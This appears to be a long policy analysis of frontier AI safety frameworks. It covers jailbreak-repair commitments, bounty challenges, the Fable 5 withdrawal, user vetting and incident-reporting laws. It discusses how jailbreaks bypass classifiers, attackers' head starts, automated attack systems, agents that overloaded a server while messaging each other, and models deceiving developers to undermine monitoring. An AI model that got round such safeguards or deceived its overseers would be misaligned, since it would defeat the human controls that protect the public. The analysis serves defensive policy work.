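A fix prevents future use of a jailbreak but doesn't affect the answers it has already produced. In its policy, Anthropic has never promised to search for earlier use, and versions 2.0 to 2.2 mentioned historical analysis only as an example. But when Anthropic defended the 30-day retention rule in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it said that the stored data allows it to research and mitigate jailbreaks.

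Anthropic's first policy was more specific about warning others. It said Anthropic would "engage in a vulnerability and incident disclosure process with other labs", subject to security and legal constraints, covering red-teaming results, national security threats and models that can copy themselves. Version 3.4 does not include this commitment. Anthropic has since promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. Under that promise, another developer would learn of the weakness only if officials passed the warning on.

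### How the promise to fix jailbreaks changed

Anthropic's policy has treated repairs in three quite different ways.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 to 2026) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic undertakes | To mitigate or patch each vulnerability that enables catastrophic harm | To show before release that it will find and fix compromises in time | To keep its protections at least as robust and continually assess the jailbreak threat |
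| When the time starts | When someone informs Anthropic | In effect, when the system is compromised | No time limit |
| How fast | "Promptly" | "Promptly enough" to prevent a meaningful rise in attackers' abilities | Not specified |
| Figure | Half the time in which catastrophe could realistically occur, as an example | None | None |

The 2023 policy sets no fixed limit on jailbreak response times, although its summary table lists "maximum jailbreak response times" among the ASL-3 measures. The full text contains only the promise of promptness and the example. The example still gave outsiders grounds to question a slow response. If Anthropic had estimated that an attack would take eight weeks and then spent seven weeks on a patch, it would have had to explain why that was prompt.

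The later wording is better in one important respect, because Anthropic had to show that compromises would be "identified and remediated promptly enough", so both slow detection and slow repair counted against it. But Anthropic judged the system as a whole before release and re-approved that judgement at least once a year. A single jailbreak that stayed open for three months wouldn't clearly violate the requirement, because Anthropic could argue that account bans and other safeguards had kept the overall risk low.

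Version 3.4 keeps the means of finding jailbreaks, including bug bounties, red-teaming and threat intelligence, but has no separate promise to fix what they find. Such a promise is arguably implied, because if a new jailbreak made the classifiers weaker than Anthropic's original system, the company would have to repair them to keep its commitment on robustness. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic also asks for a strong case that safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". A jailbreak that is patched after two days isn't sustainable in this sense, but the policy doesn't specify whether one that works for two months is.

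In a May 2025 report separate from its policy, Anthropic gave its Responsible Scaling Officer 30 days to investigate and correct any change that could materially weaken the case for its safeguards. The changes it would watch for included widely available universal jailbreaks. The deadline applied only to changes that could weaken that case, so it did not cover every jailbreak.

### A fix that is on time but too late

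Suppose a harmful project needs eight weeks of access to a jailbroken model. Under the 2023 example, the fix is due within four weeks of the report. If the fix is on time, an attacker who starts on the day of the report will lose access before finishing.

Suppose the attacker had already been using the jailbreak for five weeks when someone else reported it. If Anthropic fixes it exactly four weeks after the report, it keeps its promise, but the attacker has had nine weeks, one more than the project needed.

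In general, the attacker has access for *h* + *r* weeks, where *h* is the head start before the report and *r* is the time from report to fix. The fix prevents the harm only if *h* + *r* is less than *T*, the time the project needs. If *r* is half of *T*, for example, the head start must be shorter than half of *T*. The table applies this to the eight-week project.

| Head start | Total access if the fix takes 4 weeks | Total access if the fix takes 1 week |
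|---|---|---|
| None | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 5 weeks | 9 weeks (enough to finish) | 6 weeks |
| 7 weeks | 11 weeks (enough to finish) | 8 weeks (enough to finish) |

Under the wording of versions 2.0 to 2.2, if an attacker had a five-week head start, Anthropic would have less than three weeks left for the repair. But the company can't know how long the head start was when the report arrives. If it kept logs for 30 days, it would already have lost the first five days of the attacker's conversations, unless a classifier had flagged them. It would lose another day of evidence with each day it waited, so copying the relevant logs should be one of its first steps.

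A company can also end the attacker's access before the fix is ready by finding and banning his account, so searching the logs is as urgent as the repair. In the example, a ban two weeks after the report would limit the attacker to seven weeks of access, provided he couldn't open another account.

In 2025, Anthropic expected that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 6 to 11 days over an eight-week project. It argued that these windows would be too short for a novice building a weapon, who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledged that someone might quickly get a full plan from the model and then carry it out alone, in which case even a two-day window could be too long.

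The estimate covers only jailbreaks that anyone can find with an internet search. To use a private one, an attacker would have to discover or buy it well before bounty hunters and other researchers found it, which Anthropic thought unlikely. Anthropic also wrote that it would treat any output classifier outage that let harmful answers through as somewhat worse than a publicly known jailbreak, and that it expected such outages to be rare. Its classifiers were missing from the contractor platforms for eleven months, starting that same month, so the estimate was badly wrong for those platforms.

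### What other developers promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for fixing a jailbreak either. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a High-capability model until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. A new universal jailbreak could mean that the safeguards no longer meet this standard, but the standard covers the decision to release a model, not how long a released model may stay available with a known vulnerability. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the directions for misuse safeguards reasonable but the required level of assurance very unclear.

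OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to describing a repair procedure. Its section on critical safety incidents has parts on detection and triage, on investigation, mitigation and response, and on external reporting. These would presumably apply to a jailbreak only if OpenAI considered it serious enough to count as a critical safety incident.

The 2025 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks compared earlier do not link jailbreak repairs to capability thresholds, though the companies may make such commitments elsewhere. A universal jailbreak would undermine the safety case that Google DeepMind's governance body had accepted. The company would then have a reason to reopen the case, but no deadline for doing so. Meta would have little to repair because it would withhold a high-risk model.

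xAI's limit on harmful answers could work as a trigger for repairs. If xAI added each newly reported jailbreak to its test, and the model then answered more than one in twenty restricted questions, the company would have to fix the filters to get back under the limit. If it kept using the old test questions, the result would stay the same however many jailbreaks outsiders reported. Microsoft and Amazon do mention fixing reported problems, but they don't link this to a fixed number of days.

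### How long jailbreaks take to find

The attacker's head start depends on how hard jailbreaks are to find and on whether someone who will report them finds them first. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its classifiers by getting answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams answered all eight questions and shared $55,000. Only one team used a fully universal jailbreak, while another used a borderline one and the other two combined several techniques.

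Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the first question and that the successful attackers needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Even those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. They also had feedback that a real attacker wouldn't have, from a grading system that showed how close each answer was. They needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question.

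The jailbroken answers were usually worse than those of an unguarded model and, averaged over the eight questions, contained about 69% as many of the details graders were looking for. They scored slightly higher on one question (4.8 against 4.4), although Anthropic describes the unguarded answers as consistently much better. Participants tended to move on once they had passed, so the gap partly reflects when they stopped trying. The production classifiers were smaller than the ones in this test and had to raise fewer false alarms, which may have made them easier to bypass.

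Bug bounties turn this effort into regular reports. In 2025, Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality and how widely it worked. If a jailbreak takes 50 hours of work, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. That is good pay for most researchers, but a criminal buyer might offer more, so Anthropic may raise its rewards if it finds higher prices on black markets.

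The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards, and according to Anthropic none found a universal jailbreak. The company still expects that someone eventually will.

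These figures are all for human attackers, and automation may soon make them obsolete. In the October 2026 comparison, Anthropic's automated system matched or beat the best human entry on all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The questions were those used in bounties that Anthropic had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

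The goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, was to match or exceed the combined abilities of all bounty participants. Comparing against the best entry for each question is a fair test of that, and a harder one than comparing against the best single participant. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, tested only biological classifiers, and has not yet published the detailed account it promised. Bounty participants may also have put in less effort than a determined state would.

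When fixing a jailbreak, a company would benefit most from using the automated system to attack its own patch before relying on it. After retraining a classifier, it could run the system for two days to see whether a close variant of the reported jailbreak still works. But an attacker with a similar system could also gain a long head start, which weakens Anthropic's 2025 argument that such a head start is unlikely.

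### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A reported jailbreak played a part when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected security partners. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone.

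Anthropic writes that the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary and other officials about the findings. Greenberg Traurig's legal summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, also connects the order with a possible bypass, based on Anthropic's account.

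The two sides disagree about how Anthropic responded. SiliconANGLE reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had asked Amodei to patch or withdraw Fable 5 and that Amodei had declined. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the government's letter gave no specific details.

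Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The government treated the jailbreak as grounds for withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. On the scale Anthropic later drafted, a jailbreak that adds nothing to what other models can do would be a CJS-0.

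On the published evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about severity. But it was rating a flaw in its own product, and it compared the outputs in Amazon's report, which may not have been the worst the technique could produce. An agreed scale and an independent rater would have helped both sides. Anthropic is now developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's policy set no deadline, since it has neither a time limit for repairs nor a threshold for cyberattacks. The pressure to fix the jailbreak came from the government, which kept the model unavailable for 18 days. This was a much stronger incentive than anything in a safety framework, but Anthropic considered the flaw minor, and the fix now causes more false alarms for programmers.

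### Disputes over disclosure

Researchers who look for jailbreaks often have to break the developer's rules. Under OpenAI's usage policies, for example, a researcher who bypasses the safeguards to test them could lose access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find.

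If a company offers researchers legal protection, a criminal could claim to be a researcher after getting caught. The company can reduce this risk by protecting only people whose conduct it can check. It could require them to report promptly, stop once they have shown the technique works, and not share dangerous answers. Someone who had collected forty answers over two months and reported nothing wouldn't qualify. With conditions like these, the case for legal protection is strong, because a researcher who fears a ban may not report a jailbreak, leaving an attacker free to keep using it.

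OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological jailbreaks put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since publishing a working jailbreak gives it to everyone, and it may also work on other companies' models. In ordinary software security, researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not the company has fixed it. The deadline pushes companies to fix flaws, but publishing a jailbreak would be reckless if it gave real help with a biological weapon.

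If researchers can never mention a report, the company can leave the jailbreak open for months without the public knowing. The draft severity scale makes this worse because a jailbreak gets a lower score if the reporter keeps it confidential, which makes it seem less urgent. A reasonable compromise would let researchers publish the date of their report, the severity rating, the date of the fix and the result of a retest, while keeping the method secret. Attackers would learn very little from this, and the public could see how long fixes take.

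Telling other companies about a jailbreak can protect users of several models at once, but it also reveals a weakness to competitors, and the companies may worry about competition law. The Amazon case adds another concern. Amazon sells access to Claude and also develops its own models, and whatever its motives, its report contributed to the withdrawal of another developer's leading product. Developers may share less if they think a private warning could lead to a withdrawal, so an agreement on sharing should specify when a recipient may go to the government and whether the affected company can respond first. If a jailbreak gives immediate help with a weapon, the recipient should be free to call the authorities at once.

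## Background checks on staff and vetting of users

Developers screen employees and contractors because they may be able to copy a model's weights, change its safeguards or read users' conversations. Developers also screen customers who want a model with fewer safeguards. The two kinds of screening rely on different evidence, because a developer can interview its staff and watch them at work, while a customer may be a stranger in another country.

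### What developers promise about staff

The security appendix of Anthropic's 2023 policy doesn't mention background checks. For ASL-2 models, Anthropic wrote that "an insider risk program should tie access to job roles". For ASL-3, it added that such programmes should "require multi-party controls and incentivize reporting risks". Multi-party controls stop anyone from acting alone to take a sensitive step, such as copying the weights. Anthropic called the appendix a summary and promised a fuller list later, so the omission doesn't show that it hired people without checking them. But if it had done so, an outsider couldn't have accused it of breaking a promise. The security standards in version 2.2 don't mention background checks either.

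The 2023 appendix drew on a forthcoming report by the research institute RAND, published in 2024 as *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's researchers define five security levels by the attackers each should stop. They count bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate among the ways to steal weights, and recommend insider threat programmes and giving fewer people access. Google DeepMind's framework uses these levels to state its security recommendations, so readers need RAND's report to work out what the recommendations mean for staff.

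The EU's Code of Practice more directly commits signatories to run background checks on employees and contractors who can access unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them, and on those who might reasonably gain such access. Signatories may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. By signing the Code, Anthropic accepted a duty in Europe that neither of these versions of its own policy contained.

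This duty concerns model weights, so it might not cover a reviewer who reads flagged conversations, an engineer who can loosen a classifier, or many contractors. Any of them could do serious harm without touching the weights. The roughly 50,000 people on the rating platforms where Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers weren't running faced fewer restrictions than most paying customers, and they didn't need the weights to take advantage of that.

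### What a background check can reveal

A background check compares an applicant's claims with records that other people keep. It can confirm a name, a degree and past jobs, and may reveal a conviction, a sanctions listing or an undeclared second employer. Results vary by country because some countries restrict access to criminal or credit records and others keep poor records.

A background check can't reveal a decision that someone hasn't made yet. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in 2022, so a check at hiring would have come too early to detect the copying. Repeating the check every year or two helps somewhat, but an employee whose family is being threatened, or who has come to believe that the model weights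 belong to everyone, may still have a clean record.

A background check can also verify the history of someone other than the applicant. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. He had passed a background check and four video interviews using a real American's stolen identity. The company's security software detected him when he started loading malware onto his work laptop.

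Limiting access to model weights can reduce the risk of theft more than background checks can. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights in a given year, and a good background check halves that chance. If *n* people decide independently and each has probability *p* of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

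| Invented example | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 200 people with access, no checks | 18% |
| 200 people, all checked | 9.5% |
| 50 people, no checks | 4.9% |
| 50 people, all checked | 2.5% |
| 50 people, no checks, two needed to copy the weights | 0.1% |

Cutting the number of people with access to model weights from 200 to 50 reduces the risk of theft more than checking the backgrounds of all 200, and requiring two people to authorize access reduces it far more than either. The estimated benefit of the two-person rule is too optimistic, since a thief might persuade a colleague to help or use the colleague's login. Even so, a company that advertises its background checks but won't disclose how many people can access the weights omits the more useful information.

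### The insiders Anthropic excluded in May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has "persistent access or can request time-limited access" to the systems that process model weights, and a basic insider as one who has no such access. An engineer with standing permission therefore counts as sophisticated regardless of skill, and the standard no longer covers the employees best placed to steal the model.

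Anthropic gave separate reasons for each threshold that required the standard. For weapons, it argued, as described earlier, that a jailbreak is a likelier route to mass misuse than theft and that few employees could steal a model. For automated research, it expected the danger to come from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on theft. It still promised robust controls against basic insiders, and it also promised to strengthen its protections as it prepared for higher levels.

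The argument about research is reasonable, but the one about weapons is weaker because even a few capable employees can still pose a large risk. In the example above, 50 unchecked people create about a 5% chance of theft each year, and a single theft would be enough if the thief published the weights. The real probability may be far lower, but Anthropic's changelog contains no estimate.

A more practical defence is that engineers need the weights to do their jobs, it is very hard to stop people from stealing something they have to handle, and a company shouldn't claim it can do so before it can. But under the policy, if Anthropic couldn't meet the standard at once, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could already approve interim measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, provided they gave the same level of assurance. Keeping these insiders in scope would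 have forced the company to justify such measures or hold back Claude Opus 4.

### The standard for trusted users

Anthropic's first policy allowed "tiered access" only in limited cases. The user needed a legitimate purpose that "cannot be separated from dangerous capabilities", and Anthropic had to be able to grant access safely and with enough oversight. The policy gave the example of cancer researchers at organisations with strong, carefully vetted security.

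From October 2024, the ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to establish criteria for when it might give trusted users a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and to show that other controls would "provide equivalent levels of assurance". In version 2.2, Anthropic lists five such controls: vetting the users, securing their access, monitoring what they do, keeping logs and having a plan for incidents.

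The five controls are only examples, but they work together because each helps when another fails. Vetting keeps out people with bad intentions, and secure access stops others from using a vetted person's account. If both fail, monitoring may reveal the misuse, logs let an investigator work out what the user obtained, and an incident plan specifies who cuts off access.

It is hard to show that vetting is "equivalent" because a red team can measure how often a classifier fails by attacking it thousands of times in a week, but there is no comparable way to measure how often a vetting officer misjudges someone. The company could send in fake applications and count how many succeed, much as banks and airports test their own staff, but the criterion doesn't require this. It also no longer requires that the user's work really need the dangerous capability, which was a useful filter in itself.

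### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes

OpenAI set up its programme for security work because a prompt often doesn't reveal what the user intends. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might ask in order to fix a flaw and an attacker in order to exploit it. A classifier based only on the request will either hinder the programmer or help the attacker. Knowing who the user is makes it easier to decide whether to allow the request.

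The programme began in February 2026 as a pilot, with an invitation-only level for researchers and teams who wanted more permissive models. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI was planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed verification. It was relying less on restricting what its models could do and more on checking who used them. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* lists the next groups as federal, state and local government users, companies that protect large numbers of downstream users, and smaller providers of critical infrastructure.

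The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Its Most Permissive Cybersecurity Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with safeguards adjusted for tasks such as code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for authorised vulnerability research.

The two levels give users very different capabilities. OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model accessed through Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Blue membership therefore adds very little for this kind of work, and the most important vetting decision is whom to admit to Red.

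OpenAI tightened access again for *GPT‑6 Cyber*, released on 5 November. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an organisation needs Daybreak Red membership and a further approval. It must also use single sign-on, which lets staff reach the model only through their employer's login system, and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. If an employee leaves, the employer can end their access by closing one account.

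TrustList also cites a report that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI is therefore using vetting to protect a model at a level for which its 2025 framework sets out no safeguards.

OpenAI's usage policies still apply to vetted users. OpenAI forbids data theft, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing, so it can remove a member who does any of these. It also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. This should reduce accidents, such as an agent entering another company's network, but it does little to stop a user who lies about which systems they have permission to test.

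Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a narrower group of selected security partners. The 30-day retention rule covers that model, so Anthropic or a cloud provider normally has records of how the partners used it. For biology, Anthropic's current policy requires access controls for exempted users but does not specify any checks on applicants.

### Microsoft's proposal for customer checks

A developer can vet only its own customers. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft proposed mandatory know-your-customer checks across the industry, including at the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Similar rules require banks to identify their customers. The proposed checks would cover anyone who obtains computing power on the scale needed for the most advanced models, or "elevated access to high-risk capabilities".

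The provider would establish who the customer is and, to guard against shell companies, who ultimately controls the access. For example, if a firm registered last month rents ten thousand chips through a reseller, the provider would have to identify the people behind both. It would then monitor for signs of a stolen account, evasion or serious misuse. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* reports that the checks would cover intermediaries, and that Microsoft says it already scales its checks to risk on Foundry, its platform for AI models.

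Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has also presented the checks as protection against the misuse of open-weight models, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). This is a good idea because someone who downloads a model is no longer subject to the developer's monitoring but may still need to rent a server. However, running a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training one, so a criminal who rents a handful of chips might never reach the threshold for checks. Lowering the threshold would catch more criminals, but it would also mean collecting identity documents from students and small businesses.

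Microsoft sells cloud services and can afford a large compliance department, while a small competitor may struggle. Microsoft suggests that larger providers share their tools with smaller ones, which would help somewhat. Smith wants a law in the first half of 2027. KBY Technologies, relaying other outlets, reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto such a bill.

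### Exclusion, stolen logins and false identities

The people who find it hardest to pass a check aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A freelance researcher in Nairobi who has reported forty software flaws may lack the employer, public address and legal department that a bank's security team has. OpenAI uses a similar concern to argue for wider access. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the company opposes limiting powerful systems to a small group of approved partners and wants to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. OpenAI also earns money from each customer it admits, but its argument is still strong for security work, because small hospitals and volunteer-run software projects need defending too.

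Foreign researchers face an extra obstacle because governments can bar them by nationality. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had to shut off both models for everyone. A company that had already recorded every trusted user's passport could have kept the models available to its American users. This would have been less disruptive, but it would also have made it easier to exclude people by nationality, and governments might order it more often.

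Vetting also makes each approved account more valuable to a thief. Single sign-on and a second proof of identity stop someone who has only bought a password, but they do much less against an attacker who controls a laptop where the owner has already logged in. The activity then appears to come from the approved user on their usual device, so the company has to detect the attack by noticing that the requests have changed.

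A false identity, unlike a stolen account, has no victim who might report it. The suspected state-backed group that misused Claude Code in 2025 told the model that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm. A group willing to take the time could register a cybersecurity firm, build a website and tell a vetting officer the same story.

Even a good check lets a few malicious users through. Suppose 5,000 people apply, 5 of them malicious, and the company rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 4% of the honest ones. It would admit one attacker and turn away about 200 honest researchers. Stricter checks might stop that attacker but also turn away several hundred more honest researchers. If the model helps find software flaws, that could leave the public less safe overall. Refusing hundreds of honest people is easier to justify for a model that helps with pandemic viruses, because a single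 successful attack could kill millions and defenders gain less from wide access.

### A biologist asks for relaxed filters

Suppose a university virologist studies why vaccines against a respiratory virus lose their effect. The classifiers block about a third of her questions, and she asks the developer to switch them off for her laboratory. Both the case and the procedure are invented. The procedure combines the five controls in Anthropic's criterion with the older test of need.

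| Check | What the developer does | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Compares her passport with a live video call | A stolen identity with good forged documents |
| Position | Phones her department on a number from the university's website, not from her application | A real employee with bad intentions |
| Project | Asks for the approval of the university's biosafety committee | Work outside the approved project |
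| Need | Has a biologist read twenty of the blocked questions | Questions she chose to make the request look harmless |
| Control | Finds out who funds the laboratory and who else will use the account | An undeclared collaborator |
| Security | Requires university login, a second proof of identity and named users | A laptop taken over after login |

She passes every check. The reviewer finds that eighteen of the twenty questions concern how antibodies recognise the virus, and two concern changes that could help it spread. The developer therefore relaxes the classifiers for the antibody questions instead of switching them off, and leaves them in place for anything about making a virus more transmissible or obtaining a dangerous strain. The exemption lasts six months and covers her and two named colleagues. With her written agreement, the developer keeps the laboratory's conversations and runs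 slower checks on them afterwards.

In the fourth month, the scientist's account sends sixty requests in one night from a country where the laboratory has no staff, and several are about transmission. The developer suspends her exemption before calling her, since an honest scientist would lose at most a day's work. She explains that she is at a conference and that the questions about transmission were for a talk. The developer confirms this with her department and restores access.

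If it had been a thief, the suspension would have stopped further answers but couldn't have recalled the ones already given. One of the named colleagues could also do damage slowly by asking a few plausible questions a week within the permitted topic. The narrow exemption limits what such a person could learn, and the logs would help an investigator afterwards, but neither would necessarily raise an alarm.

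A retired virologist with the same project but no university affiliation would fail the checks on position and project, even if she was honest. The developer could let a recognised laboratory sponsor her and host her account, so that the laboratory's biosafety committee reviews her work. She would lose some independence, and the laboratory would take on responsibility for a person it doesn't employ. If no laboratory agreed, the developer should probably refuse her access for work on dangerous viruses and tell her what evidence would change the decision.

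## Handling and reporting serious incidents

Suspending a virologist's account for a day is routine. If a thief had sent the sixty requests and the answers had given him a usable way to make a virus spread faster, the developer would have had a serious incident. It would have had to decide whether to restrict the model for everyone, whom to warn and which governments to notify, probably before it knew exactly what had happened.

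### From the first alert to the published account

The work has six steps, which often overlap.

1. Classify the event. Staff decide whether it is an incident, how severe it is and which teams to call.
2. Contain it. If a user is causing the harm, the company suspends accounts or restricts the model. If the model itself is causing it, staff halt the run, cancel the model's passwords and may lock away its weights so that nobody can start another copy.
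3. Preserve the evidence, including the logs and the state of any affected machines.
4. Notify victims, other companies and the authorities.
5. Investigate the cause, the extent and the damage.
6. Publish an account that others can learn from.

Containing an incident can conflict with preserving evidence, because wiping a compromised machine stops an attack but also destroys its traces. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's security team rebuilt a server that the company's AI agents had overloaded, which also erased messages the agents had been leaving for one another. The people leading the response didn't yet know what those messages meant.

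OpenAI describes its procedure in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. An internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan sets out how staff should decide whether an event is an incident, rate its severity and alert the right teams. OpenAI may first learn of an event from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Response teams then contain the incident and look for its root cause, and the company determines whether it must report to a government. The published summary doesn't give the severity levels, identify who can order a shutdown or set any time limit beyond the legal ones. A later review of the lessons is optional, since OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed".

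Other companies' commitments are looser or cover fewer steps. xAI's August 2025 framework lists steps the company could take if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, such as telling the police, cutting off the accounts involved and shutting down the system. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model reaches one of the company's thresholds and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Amazon's framework provides for escalation and response procedures, and Microsoft's provides for channels for reporting concerns. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy no longer promises shutdown exercises. The company covers incident response in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

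California's SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to follow that description. This makes a precise description more valuable to the public but riskier for the company. A developer that promises to halt a dangerous run within ten minutes breaks the law if it takes twenty, but it would almost never break a promise to act "as appropriate".

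### Three sets of reporting rules

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required developers to report critical safety incidents since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets fixed deadlines for these reports for companies that sign it. According to METR, the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

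| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
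| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | When it becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
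| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025 |

Both state laws require developers to send 24-hour reports to a different recipient, a suitable authority such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. In Europe, the Commission could not take enforcement action during the first year. Its powers to demand information and recall models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

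The two states define a critical safety incident in the same way, as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows. Any of four events counts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
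- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

Only deception can trigger a report before anyone has suffered harm. If a thief copied a model's weights and put them online, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft in either state until someone was hurt or the losses became catastrophic. This is a serious weakness, because the best time to warn the authorities about stolen weights is before anyone uses them. California's legislators evidently saw that a theft could matter without an injury, since the definition in SB 53's whistleblower protections also includes thefts of weights that result in damage to property.

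The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the definition covers deaths, serious physical or mental injury, permanent disruption to critical infrastructure and large security breaches, such as the theft of model weights. Companies have two days to report a permanent infrastructure disruption and five to report a serious security breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The Code allows ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

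European reports must also contain more. The two states ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Under the Code, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, a company must also describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective action and the root cause. It must update the report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then file a final version within 60 days. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases rather than rely on customers to complain. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

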